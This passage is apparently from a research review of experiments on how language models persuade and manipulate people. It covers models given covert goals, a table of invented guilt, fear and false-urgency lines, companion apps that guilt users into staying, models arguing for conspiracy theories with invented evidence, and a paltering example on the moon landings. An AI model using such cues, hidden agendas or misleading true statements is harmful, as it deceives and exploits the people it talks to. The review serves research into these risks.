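None of these designs gives a clean answer, but the British data allow a rough estimate of how much of the chats' advantage could come from their extra claims. The chats beat the messages by about 3 points. Conversations across all the British experiments contained 5.6 claims on average, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. Even if the written messages had contained no claims, the claims in an average chat would account for about 1.7 points (5.6 × 0.30), or roughly half of the gap. If the messages had contained three claims, the extra claims in the chats would account for only 0.8 points, about a quarter.

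The estimate is higher if early claims matter more than later ones. Under that assumption, the speed-cap experiment implies that each doubling of the number of claims adds about 2.6 points. If a chat made twice as many claims as the message, most of its advantage would then come from the extra claims. But the cap also changed other things, including the length and speed of the replies, so this probably overstates the share due to claims.

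Researchers could narrow this range by having people read the model's side of a stranger's conversation about the same issue. These readers would see as many claims as someone who chatted, but the model would not be responding to them.

For policy opinions, a reasonable guess is that about half of a conversation's advantage over a written message comes from additional claims, though the true share could be much higher or lower. If a chat shifted opinions by 10 points, about 7 would come from what fits into 200 words and 1 or 2 from additional claims. The last 1 or 2 would come from everything else a conversation adds, such as more time to think and answers to the listener's own objections.

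## Do models persuade more when told to manipulate?

In the British experiments, the information prompt persuaded people more than storytelling, moral reframing or deep canvassing did. Those three techniques are recognised forms of honest persuasion. A canvasser who listens to a voter for ten minutes and then tells a true story about her own life hasn't tricked anyone. The result is therefore little evidence about whether a model would persuade better by frightening people, making them feel guilty or deceiving them.

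Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this more directly in nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments had 10,101 participants and covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

### Three arms and eight cues

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned each of them at random to one of three arms:

- **Instructed model:** the prompt gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use specific manipulative cues.
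- **Goal-only model:** the prompt gave the model a covert goal but didn't tell it to use the cues. It also told the model not to invent information or deceive the participant.
- **Flip cards:** participants used no AI. They turned over cards with arguments or reviews that favoured one side.

In the policy experiments, people considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger but with worse or less certain side effects. The researchers invented the funds and the supplements. People who talked to a model had at least five exchanges with it.

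The eight cues come from the work of El-Sayed and colleagues, and the team chose them with the help of outside experts. These invented examples show how a model might use each one to argue for facial recognition:

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "Could you face the parents of the next missing child?" |
| Appeal to fear | "Without it, no train in this country is safe." |
| Maligning an out-group | "The people who oppose this are protecting criminals." |
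| Doubt about the person's sources | "The newspapers will never tell you the truth about this." |
| Doubt about the person's own perception | "You're confused. You agreed with me a minute ago." |
| False promise | "Your street will have no more burglaries." |
| Pressure to conform | "All your neighbours have accepted it." |
| False urgency | "You have to decide today." |

A second model checked every reply in the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of the instructed model's replies and 8.8% of the goal-only model's. The most common cues were fear, maligning and guilt.

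The 8.8% suggests that a covert goal can bring out manipulation by itself. The team also ran simulated policy conversations, in which another model played the participant, and added a version that simply helped the person decide. That version used cues in 1.9% of its replies, against 22.3% for the goal-only model and 64.5% for the instructed one. (Both of the last two figures are far higher than with real people, so simulated participants seem to be a poor guide to how often a model manipulates.)

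### What the instruction added

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change differently from the political experiments. They counted a belief as strengthened if the person moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale they already favoured, for example from 60 to 80 or more. They counted it as switched if the person crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards supported. The table gives the share of people whose beliefs met each definition, calculated from the published results and rounded.

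| Outcome | Flip cards | Goal-only model | Instructed model | Significant gain from the instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Policy, switched | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
| Finance, switched | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
| Health, switched | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |

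On policy, both models beat the cards, and telling the model to manipulate made no detectable difference. A modest gain is still possible, since the published counts are consistent with anything from a drop of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 6 in the share of people who strengthened their view.

In finance, both models were much more effective than the cards, and the instruction added 7 points to one of the two outcomes.

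On health, the share of people who switched supplements was 14 points higher with the instructed model than with the goal-only model, the largest gain in the study. But the goal-only model was weak there, and strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards. Participants rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the instructed model and more than 4 for both models on policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training on health made it stick to its script and become repetitive. If so, some of the 14-point gain may have come from the instruction to use cues making the model talk more freely, rather than from fear or guilt.

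The researchers also measured whether people acted, by asking them to sign a petition, consult an adviser, or spend or invest some of their bonus. The two models performed about equally on all six measures of action. The widest gap was in finance, where 62% of the instructed model's participants invested bonus money, compared with 60% of the goal-only model's.

Results also varied by country, mainly between India and the other two countries. Indian participants were more likely to commit money or sign up in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pool all three arms, including the cards, so they may reflect how people in each country respond to surveys and offers in general.

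### More cues, but not reliably more persuasion

In the policy experiments, telling the model to manipulate more than tripled its propensity to use manipulative cues but barely changed how effectively it shifted beliefs and actions. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that neither measure is a proxy for the other.

They also checked whether conversations containing a particular cue ended in more belief change. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on people's sources were associated with more. They corrected these figures after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. They also tested many combinations of cue and outcome without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the associations could be due to chance.

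Even the solid results are only correlations, since the model chose when to use each cue. For instance, it may appeal to fear when a person keeps disagreeing, so fear would appear in conversations that were already failing.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result about propensity and efficacy for everyday advice. In the study, 1,035 British and American adults asked GPT-4o questions such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful, such as promoting risky investments, or benevolent. The researchers then scored the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. The scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved.

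This test is weak because it used the absolute size of the change. Moving 10 points away from the model's position counted the same as moving 10 points towards it, and careless use of the slider could also count as a change. That would obscure any real relationship. But when the researchers asked language models to predict belief change directly, the predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so the conversations contained some information about who would move that the detectors missed.

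*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern, with stronger manipulation going with a stronger response. Its 120 participants saw neutral replies and replies that invoked authority, urgency, popularity or the common good. On the paper's "behavioral vulnerability" index, which runs from 0 to 1, the manipulative replies scored between 0.46 and 0.58 and the neutral ones 0.22. But the index adds together compliance, poorly calibrated trust and emotional reaction. A message that upsets people raises the score even if nobody changes their mind or does anything, so the result is weak evidence about persuasion.

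### What the Google DeepMind study compares

The goal-only model also hid its purpose and argued for one side. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, so by their definition this model may have been manipulating people too. The study therefore measures what extra cues add when a model is already arguing covertly for one side. It doesn't compare manipulation with open, honest argument. A finding of no difference between the two models could mean either that manipulation adds nothing or that both models were manipulating.

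Participants also saw few cues. About 70% of the instructed model's replies on policy contained none. In a conversation with five replies, a participant would have seen about 1.5 replies with a cue, compared with about 0.4 from the goal-only model. About one additional reply with a cue per conversation would need a large effect to show up in the results.

The counts are uncertain. On clear examples, the judging model matched the experts' labels about 95% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, it matched human raters only 57% of the time. Experts and ordinary people agreed with each other on the hard cases no more often than chance would predict. This probably matters little for the comparison between the two models, since the same judge read both. If three in ten of its flags were wrong for each model, the rates would fall to about 21% and 6%, which is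 still a large gap.

A more important limitation is that the team counted manipulative cues only in policy conversations, the only ones on which it had validated the judge. The instruction to manipulate affected persuasion in finance and health, where the number of cues is unknown, but not in policy, where the cues increased. So the study can't connect any gain in persuasion to an increase in manipulation.

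The stakes were also low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ethical concerns make it difficult to evaluate manipulation in realistic settings, and researchers still have a limited understanding of how manipulation works.

### Hidden goals in shopping and personal advice

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports effects that look much larger. The researchers gave 233 people hypothetical problems, either purchases (a fitness tracker, weight-loss medication, an online clothes shop) or emotional difficulties such as a quarrel with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap pre-order that resembled a scam. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

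Each participant talked to one of three agents. The neutral agent tried to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering the participant to a particular harmful option. The third agent had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

In the emotional problems, people shifted to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative agent, 41.5% with the agent that had the tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral one. In the purchases, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative agents. The neutral agent's rate is 28.3% in the paper's results section and 35.8% in its abstract, but the gap is large either way.

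Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to sway people and that adding a list of tactics makes little difference. But their "simple" manipulative agent, which lacked only that list, had more than a hidden goal. It earned points for steering people to harmful options, knew their personality traits, and had instructions to consider their vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. So the experiment doesn't show that an innocuous-looking commercial goal would have the same effect.

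The second half agrees with the Google DeepMind policy result, but the evidence is weak because each combination of agent and type of problem had only about 39 people and the tactics had mixed effects. Compared with the neutral agent, the tactics agent raised ratings of its favoured purchase by 0.68 standard deviations, against 0.48 for the agent without the list. In the emotional problems, the tactics agent had the smaller effect, at 0.34 against 0.56. When it had the list, the model mostly chose pleasant tactics, such as charm and making people feel good. It used guilt trips in only 5.1% of its replies about emotional problems and 2.4% of those about purchases.

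The tactics may also make people more suspicious. In the purchases, 29% of people who dealt with the tactics agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 13% for the other manipulative agent and none for the neutral one.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a larger experiment with a more realistic choice in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book, which the readers believed they would receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. A randomly chosen fifth of the products they saw were "sponsored". Some people used a search page and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column of the table scores how well people could name the promoted books afterwards, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

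| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| As above, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format by itself added almost nothing to the share of people who picked a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the models were told to persuade. The five models were about equally persuasive.

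The models did this partly by making the other books look worse. They praised nearly every sponsored book, but added warnings and caveats to the others or described them in a flat sentence or two. These caveats and flat descriptions were the strongest predictors of a sponsored choice, though this too is only a correlation. The models rarely made things up. Each caveat may well have been true, in which case the models were paltering, or misleading people with true statements.

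The descriptions of sponsored books used less analytical language than the other descriptions. This is quite different from political persuasion, where factual argument accounted for much of the effect.

The warning and the labels reduced the sponsored share by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Telling the model to hide its intent reduced the share by 20.5 points, because the model toned down its tactics. So concealment doesn't explain why persuasion worked here. People who knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books still followed its advice more than half the time.

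Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone $1 in place of the book they had picked. Between 30% and 39% of people in each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models had created real conviction. The books cost $7.40 on average, and most people in every group still took the dollar, so few of them can have cared much about the choice.

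Selling more doesn't necessarily involve manipulation. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 commercial websites of a sales agent made by Tannenbaum's own company. The agent raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, with a confidence interval from 5.1% to 14.9%. It told visitors that it was an AI, and it was trained with examples that taught it not to make claims the catalogue didn't support. Returns and complaints stayed within limits the company had set in advance. No version of the agent was told to manipulate, so the trial can't show whether manipulation would have increased sales or only led to more returns.

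### Companion apps that don't want to say goodbye

The clearest commercial use of guilt is in companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot and earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six such apps reply when a user tries to leave, collecting 200 replies from each. Five used some kind of emotional manipulation in 37.4% of replies on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. GPT-4o wrote the users' messages, although the abstract calls them "real farewells".

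The team then tested the same kinds of reply in an experiment. In it, 1,161 adults each chatted with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye, as instructed. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and people could then leave or stay. In a later study, other people read one of the manipulative replies, or a slightly different neutral one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

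| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Likely to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

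Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint was the most effective, and it worked through curiosity. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra time or messages. Some people wrote back because they were angry. Of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite to the chatbot.

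The needy message, which relies most on guilt, was the least effective of the five and made people much more likely to say they would quit. The hint did not make them more likely to say so. A company that tested these replies on its users would probably choose to appeal to curiosity, which few people would resent.

The participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and they said goodbye because the experiment required it. Guilt may work better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. De Freitas and colleagues found no difference between conversations of 5 and 15 minutes, but both are too short to show what happens after a year. Longer contact doesn't necessarily create dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days.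 Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

### Where manipulation seems to add something

The large effects come from choices that people cared or knew little about, such as which of several suitable novels to take or which of several unbranded fitness trackers to buy. People with no settled preference, and no information except what the model supplies, have little basis for resisting its recommendation. The choices about invented funds and supplements in the Google DeepMind study were also of this kind, and the instruction to manipulate made the model more persuasive there. The instruction made no detectable difference on facial recognition, the kind of question people usually come to with some opinions and knowledge of their own.

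The pattern is suggestive, but the experiments make two kinds of comparison. Most of the large effects come from comparing a model that pushes an option with one that doesn't, and an open and honest advocate might have persuaded people nearly as much. Of these experiments, only the book experiment tested an open advocate, which did about as well as the undisclosed one. Only the Google DeepMind study and the experiment by Sabour and colleagues measure how much manipulative techniques add to pushing alone, and the gains they found are small, inconsistent or absent, apart from the puzzling health result.

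On policy opinions, the best current estimate is that fear, guilt and similar cues add little to the persuasive effect of a model that argues only one side. In purchases and personal decisions, a model with its own goal can steer many people, whether or not it uses recognisable tricks. In experiments, companion chatbots could keep people talking for another minute or so after they said they wanted to leave, but none of the participants was already attached to the companion.

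## Does persuasion by facts depend on the facts being true?

On policy questions, giving people claims seems to persuade them better than making them feel afraid or guilty. Whether that is good depends partly on whether the claims are true, because claim density includes false claims as well as true ones.

### How accurate the claims were

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the claims from their British experiments, from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The claims averaged 77, and 81% scored above 50, the cut-off for calling a claim accurate. (The cut-off is generous, since a claim that scores 55 has probably got something important wrong.)

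Changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

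The team also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings for the model, prompt, training and personal data would shift opinion by 15.9 percentage points. Conversations with these settings contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The listener would therefore hear between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one, but also about 15 true claims instead of five, so it isn't obvious that they would end up worse informed.

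Better models are not necessarily more accurate persuaders. Among open models adapted in the same way, larger ones made fewer false claims. But the share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5, one of the largest commercial models at the time, than for GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older.

Claims were much more accurate in a later experiment. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.7% of 12,681 claims from 1,448 conversations scored above 50. In three-quarters of the conversations, every claim did. The share ranged from 83.5% to 99.3% across the 60 issues. These conversations contained nearly nine claims on average, more than the British average but far fewer than the 22 in the most persuasive British settings. So a model can get nearly all of its claims right when it makes a moderate number of them, but this doesn't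 show that it could do so at the higher rate.

### Do false claims persuade better?

Persuasive models may make more false claims because false claims persuade better, since a model that invents evidence can choose whatever would convince the listener. The false claims may instead be a by-product of asking for many facts. A model told to supply as many facts as possible may run out of good evidence and add claims that only sound plausible.

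The figures for GPT-4o fit the by-product explanation. With the other prompts, the March 2025 version made fewer than 10 claims per conversation, and 78% of them were accurate. With the information prompt, it made more than 25, and 62% were accurate. If we take the counts as 10 and 25, the prompt added roughly eight accurate claims and seven inaccurate ones, so nearly half of the extra claims were wrong. These estimates are approximate because I rounded the counts and multiplied averages that the team calculated separately.

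Hackenburg and colleagues tested this question directly by telling a large open model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information. With that prompt, the model was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all their conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

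The fabrication test is weaker than it sounds because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The test compared two models that were about equally truthful, so it doesn't show how persuasive a model would be if most of its claims were false.

Accuracy and persuasion can also change separately. Fine-tuning the open models on successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points and left their persuasiveness about the same. If false claims are a by-product, developers could probably reduce them without making their models less persuasive. But they would have little commercial reason to do so if listeners reacted to false claims as they did to true ones.

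### Less accuracy on the political right

In the three elections that Lin and colleagues studied, the models that promoted the right-wing candidate made less accurate statements. In the United States, the pro-Trump model's statements scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris model's on a 0-to-100 accuracy scale. With the ordinary instructions, the gap was 2.9 points in Canada and 6.3 points in Poland.

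The fact-checker was itself a language model, so it could have been biased. To check, the team compared its ratings of 207 news articles with those of three professional fact-checkers. The AI's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the professionals' average, while the professionals correlated at only 0.62 with each other. The team also showed 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans the AI's verdicts on 80 statements from the American experiment. On average, participants agreed with each verdict, though only slightly for some.

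Lin and colleagues also found the gap when they gave 12 other models the same instructions and the opening messages of 400 participants. The pro-Trump replies were less accurate overall, by about 49 points. That figure covers only first replies, which were the least accurate part of the original conversations. The pro-Trump model became more accurate as those conversations went on.

The American gap is several times larger than the other two and may have more to do with Trump than with the right, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than Vargiu and Nai's, which is about chatbots that support right-wing positions in general. The team's examples suggest that such gaps could arise when arguing for one candidate requires more claims that the candidate's record doesn't support. The fact-checker gave 20 out of 100 to a passage suggesting that Trump might take a more nuanced approach to the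 environment, because nothing in his record supported it. It gave 25 to a passage that praised Harris for the consistency of her policies, because she had changed her position on several, including fracking.

The examples also show that the scores reflect omissions as well as false statements. One pro-Trump passage correctly reported that Trump had promised not to cut Social Security and Medicare. It scored 75, partly because it left out his earlier openness to cuts. Fact-checkers who judged each sentence separately would probably have passed it.

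### Can listeners tell?

In the expert comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and the two were about equally associated with persuasion.

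Policy questions have no answer key, however, so nobody can say which opinion participants should have ended up with. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions instead. Participants earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions on subjects such as trivia and short-term forecasts. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader should argue for the right or the wrong answer.

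| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right option | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| None (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude was better than the paid humans at both helping and misleading people. Its honest arguments raised quiz accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and its lies lowered it by 15.1. But people who took the quiz alone got only about 30% of answers wrong, so there were far fewer answers to correct than to spoil. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2 ÷ 29.8) and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right (15.1 ÷ 70.2), so by this measure its honest arguments were more effective. This may be because people who know the answer are harder to persuade, whatever the quality of the arguments.

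People also learned to distrust the model. Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success at arguing for right ones hardly changed. The human persuaders' success didn't decline in either case. When a person stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they had evidently noticed that Claude was wrong. Claude's success with these people was 72.6% before that and 60.5% afterward.

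People can more easily notice that a model is lying if they already know the answer or learn it afterwards. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed five reasoning questions with a model that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the model that was always wrong 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, which the researchers treat as no difference. Arguing for the truth helped only when people were already very confident in their answer.

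These experiments are fairly small (the first had 123 students), and their questions about physics and probability differ from political questions, such as those about tax. But a political conversation with a chatbot is usually like the version without feedback, because people aren't told afterwards which claims were false.

### Explanations for false answers

A false claim may also be more convincing when it comes with a reason. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate true and false headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then told them whether each headline was true, sometimes wrongly. Some people saw only this verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

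A wrong verdict alone lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. For false headlines, a wrong verdict raised belief by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by a further 0.32. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably better protected.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. This may be partly because of where people started. If someone already leans towards believing a true headline, an honest explanation can move them only a little further, while a deceptive one can move them most of the way down the scale. The team also hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so I put more weight on the comparison with bare verdicts.

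Explanations that didn't logically support their conclusion were less convincing. This suggests that people do assess arguments, but only the parts they can check from the text. A reader can notice that a reason doesn't support a conclusion without knowing the subject, but can't tell from the text whether an unfamiliar statistic is real.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

The four experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* are the most direct test of whether persuasion by facts favours the truth. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and accepted only people whose belief in it was between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned a model to argue against the theory (debunking) or for it (which they call bunking). After a bunking conversation, participants learned that the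 model had misled them, and a second model corrected its false claims.

The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The first used an altered version that refused almost nothing, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The instructions in the first two experiments explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence.

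| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief after bunking (points) | Fall in belief after debunking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered to refuse almost nothing | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, with the truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 |

Without the constraint, the models were on average about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them. The safety training of the standard version made almost no difference. But debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more after debunking, compared with 8% after bunking.

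The truth constraint cut bunking by more than half and left debunking about as effective as before. Bunking fell partly because the model refused and partly because its arguments became weaker, and the published figures show roughly how much each contributed.

In 14.8% of the bunking conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Once it began setting out accurate information, it often ended up arguing against the theory instead. In the other 85.2% of conversations, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of the standard model's 11.9-point effect.

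- **Weaker arguments:** if the model had never refused, the effect would have fallen from 11.9 to 7.6, a loss of 4.3 points.
- **Refusals:** replacing 14.8% of those conversations with ones that lowered belief by 14.4 points costs another 3.3 points (0.148 × (7.6 + 14.4)).

Together these come to about 7.5 points, close to the actual drop of 7.3. By this calculation, weaker arguments account for a little more than half of the drop, or almost exactly half if we subtract the refusals first. The researchers emphasize refusals more in their discussion, but a model that never refused would still have lost more than a third of its ability to mislead.

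This division is uncertain for two reasons. First, the model probably refused most often when the theory had the least true evidence behind it, so the conversations in which it complied may have been the easier ones. That would make the loss from weaker arguments look smaller than it was. Second, the researchers ran the third experiment separately, so participants weren't randomly assigned to the constrained model, and those in the third experiment were 11 years younger on average than those in the second. But debunking worked about equally well in all three experiments, so the samples were probably similarly persuadable.

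The fourth experiment used newer models with their usual safety training and again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to bunk.

| Model | Tried to argue for the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

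GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations and refused in 15.6%. So a developer can build a very capable model that mostly won't do this, but the other three developers hadn't.

Among the three models that complied, the one with the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in many other ways. But the level of falsehood varied far more here than in the British fabrication test, and there is still no sign that false claims helped. They didn't weaken persuasion much either, since Grok 4 raised belief by 21 points with mostly false claims.

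Corrections worked well. In the first two experiments, they left belief 5.8 and 3.2 points below its original level. But the correcting model had the whole transcript, answered each false claim within minutes, and spoke to people who had just read that the first model had probably lied to them. Very few people who use a misleading chatbot outside an experiment will get a correction like that.

### Misleading people with true statements

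Even with the truth constraint, and counting the refusals, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. The researchers attribute this to paltering. An invented example, for someone unsure whether the moon landings took place, might go like this:

- The American flag seems to ripple in the footage.
- NASA can't find its original tapes of the first moonwalk, and probably wiped and reused them.
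- The United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union.
- Nobody has walked on the moon since 1972.

All four statements are true, but the model has left out that a rod along the top held the flag out and that the astronauts set it swinging when they planted it. It has also left out that recordings of the television broadcast survive and that scientists around the world have studied the rocks the astronauts brought back. With that information, none of the four statements is much evidence of anything.

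The researchers call the truth of each statement "local" and the truth of the conclusion "global", and suggest that the two may be only weakly related. Their data support this. When the altered GPT-4o argued for a theory, only 26.5% of its supporting claims scored as false, though its instructions allowed it to make things up. In the experiment with the standard model, belief rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, almost the same as the overall average of 11.9.

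Each line of the moon example is accurate. The 81% accuracy rate in the British experiments comes from checking claims one at a time, so it is weak evidence of how fairly the models chose them.

### Explanation or manipulation?

Suppose the model gives the woman who opposes a tram line thirty claims in favour of it, and this time all of them are true. It doesn't mention that the building work will close her street for two years, or that a nearby city's tram went far over budget. Has it explained the case for trams to her, or manipulated her?

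People who think this is ordinary persuasion can point out that every advocate selects facts, as barristers and campaign leaflets do. Thirty true and relevant claims about trams seem to count as rational persuasion in El-Sayed and colleagues' sense. The person hearing them can also question the model, which she can't do with a leaflet. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the effect on society depends on what AI persuasion replaces. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so people who talk to a fairly accurate chatbot could end up better informed than they would have been.

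However, the barrister comparison leaves out the opposing barrister and the judge. The woman hears only one side, and the models in the British experiments had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade her. She also has little time to check the claims. The unconstrained models in the expert comparison made about 37 claims in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds, and she would spend some of that time typing. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that so many claims could leave people "drowning in information" and unable to tell what matters most.

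The philosophers' definitions give more support to the charge that she was manipulated. For Noggle, manipulation induces a mistake, and she may well leave with a false belief about the balance of evidence even though no single statement was false. For Klenk, it is enough that the persuader doesn't care whether its method shows her a good reason. A model that would have argued just as hard against the tram, had it been randomly assigned that side, comes close to meeting this condition.

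I think the critics are right that some floods of claims are manipulative, but not all are. If speed and number were enough to make persuasion manipulative, debunking would be manipulative too, since debunking models also produce many claims quickly. A better test is whether people stay persuaded once they learn what was wrong with the case they heard. The fourth conspiracy experiment came close to running this test, because people in both groups had a corrective conversation afterwards. That conversation reversed the effect of bunking, which had depended on what people didn't know, and preserved the effect of debunking, which stood up to scrutiny.

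That test works for conspiracy theories because one side is nearly always wrong. With trams, a strong case for the other side would probably move the woman back even if the first model had been fair. A more modest test for contested questions is how the model answers if she asks about the drawbacks. A model that tells her about the two years of roadworks lets her judge for herself, while one that changes the subject or hides the answer among ten more benefits takes advantage of her ignorance. Transcripts could show which the models usually do, but Hackenburg and colleagues have published only 24 from the expert comparison, because the conversations often contain personal data and could help somebody train a more persuasive model.

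## Do the same methods get people to act?

Campaigns want people to sign, donate and vote, not just agree, but most of the political experiments measured only what people said. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election studies, told reporters that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes", according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). The American Enterprise Institute's commentary *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* nevertheless applied the results to action, treating the success of dense factual claims as a challenge to campaigns that use fear, anger and hope to get people to donate or sign a letter.

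In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that the methods that work on opinions mostly did not work on actions.

### Counting real signatures

The team ran two studies with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both, which gave 17,950 responses. Each study used eight real petitions from organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the Woodland Trust and Refugee Action, and each person got one at random. As in the opinion experiments, people rated their support (here out of 7) before and after a conversation of about seven minutes, and a control group had a neutral chat. The team told the persuading models to get the person to sign without revealing that aim.

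Everyone then had the chance to sign. To be counted, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and click the button. This is a stricter test than the one in the Google DeepMind trials, which asked people whether they were willing to sign anonymously.

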